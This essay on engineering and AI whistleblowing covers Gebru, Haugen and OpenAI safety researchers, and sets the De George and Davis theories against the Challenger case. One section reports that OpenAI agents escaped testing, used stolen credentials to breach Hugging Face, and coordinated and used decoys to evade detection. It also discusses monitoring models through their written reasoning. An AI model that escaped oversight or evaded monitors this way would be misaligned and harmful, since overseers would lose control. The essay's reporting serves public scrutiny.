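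Gebru says that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that she had resigned when Google would not meet her conditions. He said that the paper went to internal review only a day before its deadline, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of her team replied that Google often approved papers at similarly short notice. Well over 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that the episode had led some employees to question their place at Google, but did not say that the company had been wrong to let her go. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell as well, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company.

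An offer to discuss a leaving date is hard to read as a resignation effective the same day. Dean's objections to the paper could still have been sincere, and nobody outside Google can tell how much they mattered compared with the email or the company's commercial interest in language models.

### Frances Haugen and the Facebook documents

Unlike Parnas and Gebru, Frances Haugen supported her warnings with internal company documents. She joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager on a team that dealt with misinformation and elections. Facebook broke up the team after the 2020 American election. Haugen took this as a sign that the company was not serious about the problem, though Facebook said it had only moved the work to other teams. Before leaving in May 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussion. She gave them to Congress and to The Wall Street Journal,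 which began publishing its findings in September. She also filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors. In October she testified to a Senate subcommittee.

Haugen had no obvious regulator to go to. An engineer who finds a faulty aircraft can report it to an aviation authority, but no American agency was responsible for a social network's effects on its users' mental health. Her complaints therefore argued that Facebook had misled investors by making public statements that its own researchers' findings contradicted.

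In the most quoted finding, 32% of teenage girls who reported feeling bad about their bodies said that Instagram, which Facebook owned, made them feel worse. Facebook replied that journalists had taken the figure out of context, and that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, girls who struggled with the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, later described the coverage as a coordinated effort to "paint a false picture of our company". The survey recorded what the girls believed about the cause of their feelings, so it could not show whether Instagram actually made them feel worse.

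Haugen's documents also showed that Facebook exempted millions of prominent users from some of its normal enforcement, a disclosure that was easier to check. Its Oversight Board, which Facebook had set up to review its content decisions, then said the company had not been fully forthcoming about the programme. The documents were much stronger evidence of what Facebook knew and did than of how much harm its products caused.

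### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had got out of a test environment. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get information for a task. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published a letter to OpenAI describing how the agents set up a message board to coordinate their work and planned to avoid detection partly by using some agents as decoys.

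California has since sued OpenAI over the attack. The break-in itself is not in dispute, but the lawsuit gives only the state's side. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that it has since admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

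Two OpenAI employees had reportedly warned about part of the problem months earlier. They told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, and the executives answered that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) takes this from a letter by members of Congress, who cite The New York Times, so the account is third-hand. It does not give the employees' names or the wording of their warning. If it is accurate, their warning, like the BART engineers', was about poor checking rather than a particular fault.

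OpenAI later produced some evidence that closer monitoring would have helped. In October it said that its new monitors had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of the incident. The test was easier than detecting the attack as it happened, because OpenAI introduced these monitors afterward, when it knew what to look for.

On 10 August Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading AI company, about recent security failures at both. Both companies sent some information, but Casar's office wrote in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither reply was as open as the members had asked. Constantin, citing a later letter from the lawmakers, reports that OpenAI's reply of 31 August did not mention the two employees'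 warnings.

OpenAI had also brought in outside investigators. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a detailed report on the attack in late August, and OpenAI gave information to Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In his 9 September letter, Senator Blumenthal cited new reporting that OpenAI may have limited this independent audit and that the agents' operation was broader than the company had acknowledged.

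### A petition and a resignation

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026 that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their open letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that 394 of the signatories, about a third, worked at OpenAI.

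These employees had more bargaining power than most engineers. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes a severe shortage of top AI researchers and pay packages of up to hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after. Employees told her they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI said it valued internal debate, but that its policy positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology.

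In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said he was leaving the AI industry. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to advance AI without acting responsibly, and of "gambling with our lives". His posts spread rapidly on X. According to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was "correct" and added: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." Curi reports that several other colleagues endorsed Coxon's concerns. Coxon received much more support from his colleagues than Boisjoly had at Thiokol.

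Politicians responded more widely than they had to earlier warnings from AI staff. Most of those calling for new rules were Democrats, but some Republicans joined them. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee that oversees the agency employing the government's AI safety researchers, said he was working on a bill with colleagues from both parties. Coxon testified before the New York City Council on 5 October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) lists other expected witnesses, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the "Right to Warn" letter covered in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Anthropic was due to send the head of the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities.

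Anthropic would have found it hard to dismiss the danger Coxon described, because it was telling investors something similar. At about the time of the hearing, The Straits Times ran the headline "Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing". Coxon and the company disagreed about whether anyone who believed this could responsibly keep building more powerful models, a question that documents and test results could inform but not settle.

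### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang, a programme manager, says she coined the term "pacing" that the July petition made popular.

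Korbak and Balesni also worked on whether people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. This method is useful only while the written reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answers. A company loses this check if it adopts a design in which more of the reasoning happens in a form nobody can read. On 1 September, The Information had published an article about such concerns over OpenAI's Astra model.

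OpenAI gave the same reason throughout. At first it said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it said that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including a number of violations, but did not say what they were.

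The researchers replied in a four-page letter, which they sent to three of OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and published. Korbak and colleagues deny being the source for the article in The Information, and say the article damaged their work to get companies to agree on limits on designs that nobody can monitor. They did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

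The three described different situations. Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, she had asked to have it removed when she no longer needed it, and the IT department had failed to act. She said the executive's messages appeared among her own in her inbox, and that when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

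Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. The researchers write that he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni said that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

More details emerged later in October. Constantin reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company, according to Constantin. Disappearing messages can look like concealment, but security-minded people also use them to protect sensitive conversations. The lost messages may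 have included evidence that could have supported either side. The chats are also harder to interpret because Redwood took part in the audit, so a conversation with one of its researchers could have been about the investigation.

The main dispute is over the rules, which OpenAI calls "clear". The researchers say the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and the company was writing its policies as it went along. They defend their conduct by the policies and norms in force at the time, which is a narrower claim than saying they broke no rule. OpenAI could strengthen its case by publishing the rule it believes each of them broke and the date it took effect, with any secrets removed. Balesni's claim about motive is an inference from the circumstances. The dismissals came soon after embarrassing coverage and questions from Congress, and that timing fits either retaliation or a genuine search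 for leaks.

Wang wrote that the three were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". She did not name anyone in that sentence, but Leopold Aschenbrenner is a well-known earlier case. *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (Woo and Palazzolo, 2024) reported that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher. According to *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo about poor security and shared it with the board after a serious incident. He says that OpenAI reprimanded him for this and then looked for a reason to fire him, settling on a document that contained nothing secret. OpenAI told The New York Times in 2024 that his concerns had not led to his departure.

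On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Casar wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the firing of three "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. The lawmakers wanted OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also wanted it to continue a pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. By their account, the pause covered training, testing and tool use.

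The signatories belonged to the minority party in the House and could not compel an answer. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, and none of the three researchers appears to have sued. The California lawsuit is about the Hugging Face attack and the company's safeguards.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR, but this has not happened. In September Altman had promised outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in "Our first phase of embedded assessments". Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The researchers also feared that remaining staff would become afraid to speak, which is harder to check from outside.

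### Which of these people were whistleblowers

Haugen is the clearest whistleblower, because she gave lawmakers, a regulator and the press facts that Facebook had kept from them. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring also count if the reports are right. Their warning was internal, but it went to people with the power to act.

The disputes involving Parnas and Gebru were mainly about judgements of risk. Parnas was an insider warning of a serious danger, but he is better described as an expert dissenter. He argued from public knowledge that nobody could build a trustworthy system, and he revealed no hidden fault in a working one. Gebru's paper was ordinary research. Her later statement that Google had ordered its withdrawal is closer to whistleblowing, because it exposed something the company had done in private. Whether it qualifies depends on whether a company that employs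 researchers to study the harms of its technology may legitimately stop them from publishing. "Pacing the Frontier" was a petition to the government, which is a form of protest.

Coxon, like Parnas, resigned publicly, and CBS News called him a whistleblower when covering his testimony. Resigning does not make someone a whistleblower, and his employer had already acknowledged the danger he described. But he was a former insider who told lawmakers that two companies were behaving irresponsibly, which fits the wider wording "wrongdoing or serious danger". He is a borderline example, and the argument for including him would be stronger with specific facts about what Anthropic did.

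Korbak, Balesni and Wang are the hardest to classify because the facts are in dispute. By their account, they were doing their jobs and disclosed nothing confidential. If so, the contacts that preceded their dismissal were not whistleblowing, even if OpenAI punished them for caring about safety. If OpenAI is right that they mishandled sensitive information, they could be whistleblowers or merely leakers, depending on whether the information revealed a danger and whether the recipient could act on it. The House Democrats who called them "apparent whistleblowers" assumed an answer to the question they were asking OpenAI.

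## When an engineer may speak out and when silence is wrong

A whistleblower can act wrongly, for example by revealing a real danger recklessly, and an engineer who stays silent may have reasons most people would forgive. Philosophers have concentrated on reports to people outside the organisation, asking when they are permissible and when they are a duty. Silence is wrong when reporting is a duty, but not when it is merely permissible.

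Much of the debate assumes that an external report needs a justification. This assumption usually rests on loyalty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, many business ethicists think that employees owe their firms loyalty, which always carries some weight even when other duties outweigh it. Reports to the public through the media raise the most ethical questions, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022), and people tend to see those who make them as either traitors or heroes.

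### De George's five conditions

The American philosopher Richard De George gave the most widely taught answer in 1981, in an article about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes his rule of thumb. Engineers may go public with information about a product's safety if:

1. the harm the product will do is "serious and considerable";
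2. they have told their superiors of their concerns; and
3. having got no satisfaction from their immediate superiors, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

Going public becomes a duty if, in addition:

4. they have documented evidence that would convince "a reasonable, impartial observer" that they are right and the company is wrong; and
5. there is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

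The argument behind the list is that people have a duty to prevent serious harm when they can, but employees also owe their company some loyalty. When the harm is grave enough, preventing it matters more than loyalty, so disclosure is permissible once the company has had a chance to fix the problem itself. But nobody has to make a huge personal sacrifice for a slim chance of helping strangers. Disclosure is therefore a duty only when the engineer can prove the danger and expect disclosure to prevent the harm.

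A programmer whose insulin pump update occasionally doubles a dose may go public if the company's board has refused to act. Going public becomes a duty if the programmer also has test logs showing that the fault can be reproduced, and a regulator has the power to order a recall.

Teachers have since softened the conditions. In the version in TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, engineers need to try internal procedures only as far as is reasonable given the danger to others and their own safety. They also need only "good reason to believe" that disclosure will probably prevent the harm at reasonable cost. *The De George Criteria*, teaching material on a case of chip testing at the defence contractor Hughes, requires a reasonable chance of success. The philosopher Robert Larmer, whom EBSCO cites, would let employees skip internal channels if someone is in immediate danger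 or if the employer could use the warning to destroy evidence. These changes matter in practice because hardly anyone has strong evidence in advance that publicity will work, and an engineer who waits for a board meeting while a dangerous train is running may act too late.

The original list requires documented evidence only for a duty to speak out, but even permission depends on harm that the product *will* do. An engineer cannot know that without some evidence, and the list does not specify how much is enough.

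### Davis's paradoxes and the theory of complicity

Michael Davis, a philosopher at the Illinois Institute of Technology, objected that this standard theory did not fit actual whistleblowers. Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, wrote of "a flood of exceptions that seem to swamp the rule". He grouped them into three paradoxes:

- **Burden.** A duty to help strangers normally covers only help that costs the helper little. Whistleblowers tend to pay heavily, so under the standard theory they would almost never have a duty to speak. Yet many of them say they had no choice.
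- **Missing harm.** The theory is about preventing harm, but some whistleblowers reveal wrongs that threaten nobody with injury, or speak when the injury has already happened. Roger Boisjoly testified about the O-rings after Challenger's crew had died.
- **Failure.** Whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they warn of, so few can have had good reason to expect success.

Davis thought the mistake was to treat a whistleblower like a passer-by who sees a stranger drowning. Whistleblowers are usually involved in what they reveal. In a passage that Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes, he proposed that their obligation may "derive from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm". Under his theory, people must reveal what they know to the public, or to someone suitable who represents it, when:

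1. the information comes from their work for an organisation;
2. they belong to the organisation voluntarily;
3. they believe that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing;
4. they believe that their work will contribute to the wrong, more or less directly, if they do not publicly reveal what they know;
5. they have good grounds for both beliefs; and
6. both beliefs are true.

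The list covers internal reporting indirectly. If telling the chief engineer would stop the wrong, the employee's work will not contribute to it, and no duty to go public arises. The list does not require disclosure to succeed. The burden is also easier to explain, because people generally accept that avoiding wrong can require more sacrifice than helping others does. For example, an inspector must refuse to forge a safety certificate even if she would lose her job for refusing.

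Davis tested the theory on Boisjoly's testimony. Boisjoly believed that Thiokol was misleading the commission about the accident, although the company said it had cooperated fully. He says the lawyers advised yes-or-no answers. If he was right about Thiokol, a witness who followed that advice would have been helping to mislead the commission. Under the theory, he had a duty to say more, even though it was too late to save the crew.

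Much depends on what counts as contributing to a wrong. *What is complicity?* applies categories developed by the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin to a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm, and who thereby contributes causally to any later misuse of it but may not be to blame. Davis avoids blaming such people by requiring a well-founded belief that the work will contribute to a wrong. But his theory also leaves out people who only stay silent about a wrong. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* argues that someone who knows a colleague is harassing students and does not report it is complicit through silence alone. If that is correct, a tester who happens to see another team's failed brake test may have a duty to report it, even if the tester's own work has nothing to do with brakes.

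### Kline's defence of the standard view

Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, argued that the paradoxes rest on misunderstandings of the standard theory or misreadings of cases such as Challenger and the Pinto. A defender of the theory could point out that Boisjoly's testimony came too late for one crew, but NASA intended to fly the shuttle again, and a false account of the accident could have left the joint unrepaired. Even if many warnings fail, the people who gave them may still have had reason to expect success. As for the burden, De George can call disclosure that requires personal sacrifice permissible and admirable without calling it a duty. On this view, though, whistleblowers who felt they had no choice demanded more of themselves than morality required.

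Kline's main objection is that complicity theory cannot explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers. A disclosure can damage a company's reputation and lower its share price, and its workers can lose their jobs. A society might well accept those losses to prevent deaths, but it has much less reason to accept them to clear an engineer's conscience.

Davis could answer that a person's reason for speaking need not be society's reason for protecting the speaker. Citizens may have a duty to tell the truth in court because lying is wrong, while the state protects witnesses because it needs convictions. But Kline's objection does expose a weakness, because an engineer can often stop contributing to a wrong by resigning quietly, which leaves the public in as much danger as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the related objection that Davis's account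 covers only current insiders. It therefore excludes Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and Edward Snowden, who exposed surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Frances Haugen, who had left Facebook before the newspaper stories began, would also be excluded.

Harm prevention is the better basis for a general duty because it explains why a former employee who can still save lives ought to speak. Complicity also gives engineers still on the project a stronger duty than a bystander has, and that duty does not disappear just because a warning would probably fail.

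### Does a company deserve loyalty?

*Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility* (Bok, 1980) gives the classic account of why whistleblowing is morally difficult. The philosopher Sissela Bok identifies three elements in it: dissent, accusation and a breach of loyalty, since whistleblowers expose their own organisation without having any official authority over it. She thinks these elements call for care but do not require silence. Dissenters should get their facts right, and accusers should be fair to the people they name. Because whistleblowing breaches loyalty, it should come only after the alternatives inside the organisation have failed or clearly would fail.

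Ronald Duska argued that whistleblowers breach no loyalty to their company, because a company is not a proper object of loyalty. *Loyalty in business?* (Corvino, 2002) sets out his two premises, that people should be loyal only where a relationship calls on them to make sacrifices without looking for a reward, and that working for a company does not call for this. If Duska is right, whistleblowing involves no conflict between loyalty and the public good. According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, he sees the conflict as one between what whistleblowers owe society and what they owe themselves, given the reprisals they can expect.

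Corvino replies that Duska's phrase "self-sacrifice without expectation of reward" can be read in two ways, and that the argument fails on both. If it means expecting nothing back, the claim about loyalty is false, since friends are loyal to each other and also expect some friendship in return. If it means making occasional sacrifices with no particular repayment in view, the claim about work is false, since plenty of people stay late to rescue a project without keeping count. Corvino still agrees with Duska that loyalty does not conflict with the duty to blow the whistle.

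Hajdin (2005), in *Employee Loyalty*, examined four versions of Duska's argument, including one based on companies' failure to return loyalty, and rejected them all. Rejecting them does not show that employees should be loyal, because Hajdin puts the burden of proof on those who say they should. He also doubted that anyone could owe much loyalty to a corporation with publicly traded shares, since it can change radically. Oxley and Wittkower treat loyalty as an expression of care, not simply as a duty or a means to mutual self-interest. If they are right, loyalty may make more sense in a small firm, because an engineer at a family company with nine staff has relationships with the company that a Boeing employee does not have with Boeing.

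Others reply by accepting that employees can be loyal and asking what loyalty requires. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Ewin (1993) describes an executive at Procter & Gamble who furiously insisted that the company made the best toilet paper on the market. The executive was loyal to a company with high standards, and would have stopped being loyal if it had lowered them. An employee with this kind of loyalty wants the company's mistakes "revealed and corrected", while one who is loyal to a particular manager out of personal gratitude has a motive to hide that manager's mistakes. Larmer goes further, arguing that an employee who exposes wrongdoing can be acting in the employer's real interest, whatever the employer thinks.

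Ewin's kind of loyalty supports a report to the board more clearly than one to a newspaper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* describes a "loyal opposition" that criticises an organisation but stays within limits compatible with the organisation's interests. If such opposition fails, the organisation may forfeit its claim to loyalty, or other claims may override it. A company that has knowingly faked its brake tests has arguably forfeited its claim. A company that has made an honest but dangerous mistake keeps its claim even if others override it, so an engineer who reports the mistake should still avoid harming the company more than the warning requires.

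### What an employer can fairly ask

Even if Duska is right about loyalty, employers have other grounds for complaint. Employees usually promise to keep confidences, and they accept pay and access on that basis. The Ethics Centre considers breaking this promise a moral wrong separate from disloyalty. It also points out that colleagues may lose their jobs because of a disclosure. These colleagues may have had no part in the wrongdoing.

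Some secrets also protect people outside the company. A file that reveals a safety fault may contain patients' records, or instructions that a hacker could use. Bellaby (2017), in *The ethics of whistleblowing*, accepts that intelligence agencies need some secrecy to do their work but argues that too much has allowed serious abuse. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, calls unauthorised disclosure of state secrets "political vigilantism", because the whistleblower crosses a boundary the state has set and so challenges how others use power. She thinks such disclosure can be justified if the whistleblower acts with restraint and reveals something the public ought to know.

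An engineer who decides alone that a company's confidentiality rules do not apply is acting like a vigilante, claiming an authority that colleagues with worse judgement could also claim. If many did so, managers would restrict information to a few trusted people. Engineers might also stop writing frank reports about their own failures, making those failures harder to fix, which can endanger the public.

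These are good reasons to limit what an engineer reveals and to whom, but they rarely justify complete silence about a grave danger. Someone who discovers that outsiders can open a chemical plant's valves remotely should not post the method online. Reporting the flaw to a safety regulator, without including the customer list or unrelated designs, protects most of what the company can legitimately keep secret. But Bellaby identifies a weakness of restricted disclosure in the oversight of intelligence agencies, where nobody outside can see whether the overseers are doing their job if they also work in secret. An engineer whose regulator ignores a serious warning has a stronger case for going to the public.

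### Can morality demand a career?

Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is good but goes beyond duty, like running into a burning house to save a stranger. De George's conditions leave room for such acts. Tyler Shultz, for example, reported the blood-testing company Theranos to a state regulator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dealing with the company's lawyers cost him and his family hundreds of thousands of dollars. It seems harsh to say that a junior employee who foresaw that cost and stayed silent had done wrong.

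Engineers, however, have made a promise that most junior employees have not. The codes of their professional societies put public safety first, and the public trusts them partly for that reason. Firefighters cannot refuse every dangerous fire by saying that bravery is optional, but their fire service trains them, pays them for the danger and sends them in as a team. An engineering society that asks its members to risk their livelihoods without offering them help has a weaker claim on them.

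The personal risk of speaking out also varies greatly. A well-known AI researcher with savings and several job offers risks less than a new graduate whose visa depends on the employer. If risk can excuse silence, it excuses the graduate more readily, and the researcher has the stronger duty to speak for both.

Even the risk of losing a career does not excuse everything. An engineer with a family to support may have no duty to call a newspaper, but must not sign a false test certificate or lie to an accident investigator, because those acts would make the engineer a participant in the wrong. Other ways of speaking out are less risky, such as putting an objection in writing or answering honestly when a customer asks, and fear of losing a career is a much weaker excuse for failing to do these.

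### The Challenger engineers under both theories

On the night of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and told NASA to go ahead with the launch. The engineers could have repeated their objection to NASA, gone to more senior officials there or called a journalist. De George and Davis judge these choices on different grounds.

| | De George | Davis |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was it? | Seven lives were at risk | The managers must have been doing wrong, not just misjudging a risk |
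| Had they tried inside? | They had tried their superiors, but not Thiokol's board | This matters only if an internal report could still have stopped the launch |
| Was the evidence good enough? | They had memos, photographs and test data, but no comparison of all the flights | They had good grounds for their belief about the danger, and it was true |
| Would speaking have worked? | A senior NASA official would probably have stopped the launch; a journalist probably could not have | This is not a condition |
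| Were they involved? | This is not a condition | Thiokol's recommendation relied on their work on the seals |

Under De George's original wording, the engineers were not permitted to go public, because they had not gone to Thiokol's board. But the shuttle took off less than fifteen hours after the teleconference began, so the softer wording, which requires only the steps that are reasonable given the danger, fits the case better. It would have permitted a call to a journalist. It is much harder to establish that the engineers had a duty to go public, because a journalist would have needed time to check a technical claim about rubber seals, and even the evidence was open to dispute. The general manager, Jerry Mason, later testified that it had been clear the engineers would not reach a unanimous decision, but Boisjoly remembered Mason asking whether he was the only one who wanted to fly.

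Davis's theory applies only if Thiokol was doing serious wrong, and an honest mistake about a seal would not be enough. But after NASA, their customer, objected, Thiokol's managers reversed a safety recommendation without their engineers' agreement and presented the result to NASA as an engineering assessment. This is close enough to deception about a mortal danger to count as serious wrongdoing. When NASA's Stanley Reinartz asked if anyone disagreed, the engineers' silence helped make the new recommendation look sound, so under Davis's theory, they had a strong reason to answer him.

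They should therefore have told NASA on the call that they still opposed the launch. This would have harmed them less than going to the press and been more likely to work. The case for telephoning Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, is weaker. NASA was Thiokol's customer, so the call would have gone outside the company without making anything public. If they had known that nobody would tell him about the O-rings, both theories would have strongly supported calling him. But they had just explained the danger to several NASA managers and could reasonably assume that such a serious dispute would reach the people in charge of the launch. They had no duty under either theory to call a journalist that night, since no newspaper story was likely to stop the launch or keep their work from contributing to it.

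### Evidence for a danger that may never come

Boisjoly could point to blackened grease on a recovered booster, but AI researchers who fear a catastrophe have no earlier one to examine. The work that worries them is also often legal. De George's first condition concerns harm that a product *will* do, but when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic endorsed Jacob Coxon's warning, he wrote that AI "could" kill all humans.

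The other conditions do not fit much better. Reasonable, impartial experts disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is, so no document is likely to convince all of them. A researcher also has little reason to be confident that publicity would prevent it, especially when several companies are developing similar models and at least one has already told investors about the danger. Under the original conditions, such researchers would almost never have a duty to go public. It is uncertain whether they would even be permitted to, because that depends on how probable a harm must be to count as one that "will" happen.

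A rule that requires documented proof also encourages engineers to copy confidential material, since the best evidence is usually confidential. Such copying is the conduct employers most object to, and it can be a reason for dismissal.

Davis's theory works better under uncertainty because a company can do wrong without causing harm. Exposing people to a serious risk without good reason may be wrong even if the disaster never happens. Davis means moral wrongdoing, so the law does not settle the question. But people may still disagree about whether the company has a good reason. Someone at an AI company, for example, may sincerely believe that the technology will be safer if a careful company develops it than if a rival does. A colleague who disagrees needs an ethical argument as well as a forecast.

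A lower standard of proof is easier to defend with some simple decision theory. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Let *L* be the harm that a report would prevent on average if it is, and let *F* be the harm the report would do if it is a false alarm. Reporting does more good than harm, on average, when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*)

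Suppose a fault in the insulin pump would kill ten people and a public warning has an even chance of preventing all ten deaths, so *L* is five. A false warning would frighten some patients into switching off pumps that work, and one of them would die, so *F* is one. The programmer should then warn the public if the probability of a fault is above 1/6, or about 17%, which is far below what most people would call proof.

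A confidential report to the regulator would not frighten patients. If it has the same chance of preventing the deaths, and a false report has only a one-in-twenty chance of causing a death by diverting inspectors from other work, the threshold falls to about 1%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the standard of proof should depend on the recipient. An engineer needs less evidence to ask a colleague a question than to call a regulator, and less to call a regulator than to call a newspaper.

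A lower standard lets engineers warn earlier. Engineers who wait for conclusive evidence of a rare disaster may get it only from the disaster itself, and a catastrophe that affected everyone would leave no chance to learn from it. But a lower standard also produces many false alarms. If engineers went public whenever the probability was 17%, about five in six of their warnings would be wrong. Each false alarm could delay a useful product or damage an innocent person's reputation. After several, a regulator may stop reading carefully, which lowers the chance that a true warning will prevent anything. That reduces *L* and raises the threshold for everyone who reports later.

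The formula is unreliable for very large harms. If *L* is a million times *F*, the threshold is about one in a million, and nobody can distinguish a one-in-a-million risk of AI catastrophe from no risk. Anyone with a frightening enough story could then justify any disclosure. So if engineers may disclose at a lower probability of harm, the facts supporting that probability must meet a stricter standard.

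Researchers can usually meet the stricter standard, because documenting a company's conduct is much easier than predicting the future. The OpenAI employees who reportedly warned about poor monitoring had to show that the company was testing powerful models without watching them properly, but they did not have to predict the Hugging Face attack. Similarly, a researcher who tells a regulator that an employer skipped a promised safety test should be able to prove it. The regulator can then ask other experts how dangerous the omission was.

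## Why people who see a danger stay silent

In the late 1960s the American psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley studied why witnesses to an emergency so often do nothing. They doubted that indifference alone explained it. In their model, a bystander must get through five steps to help: noticing that something is happening, interpreting it as an emergency, taking personal responsibility, knowing what to do, and acting. A person who stops at any of these steps does not help, and to everyone else the result looks the same whichever step it was.

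An engineer who sees a danger at work goes through five steps before reporting it, similar to those in Latané and Darley's model of how bystanders respond to emergencies. Many engineers can end up staying silent even if each is likely to get through any one step. If an engineer had an 80% chance of getting through each step, the chance of getting through all five would be 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. The model fits workplaces imperfectly because Latané and Darley studied strangers in emergencies that lasted minutes. An engineer may live with a problem for months, talk it over with colleagues and change their mind more than once.

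### Noticing the problem

People in a hurry can fail to notice a problem in front of them. In 1973 Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students across the Princeton campus to give a talk. Each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. Some of the hurried students may have seen the man without realizing he needed help.

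Engineers work under time and budget pressure more than most people do. The Royal Academy of Engineering asked people whether time or budget limits frequently harmed their work. Among engineers and technicians, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 47 percentage points, while the general British workforce was almost evenly split.

Slow changes are also hard to notice. Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman (2009) asked volunteers to approve other people's estimates of the money in a jar. The volunteers were more likely to accept inflated estimates if the figures had risen gradually over many rounds than if they had jumped suddenly. Similarly, an engineer who compares this week's test with last week's can miss a drift that would be obvious next to the original specification.

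### Deciding that it is serious

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of how NASA and Thiokol came to accept damaged O-rings. It starts when a part behaves in a way its design does not allow. Engineers investigate, find a reason to think the fault is tolerable, and go ahead. When nothing terrible happens, they take this as evidence that the fault is acceptable. The next, slightly worse fault then only has to seem tolerable compared with this one. In Vaughan's account, the people involved were mostly following their organisation's procedures. This makes whistleblowing less likely, because nobody sees any wrongdoing to report.

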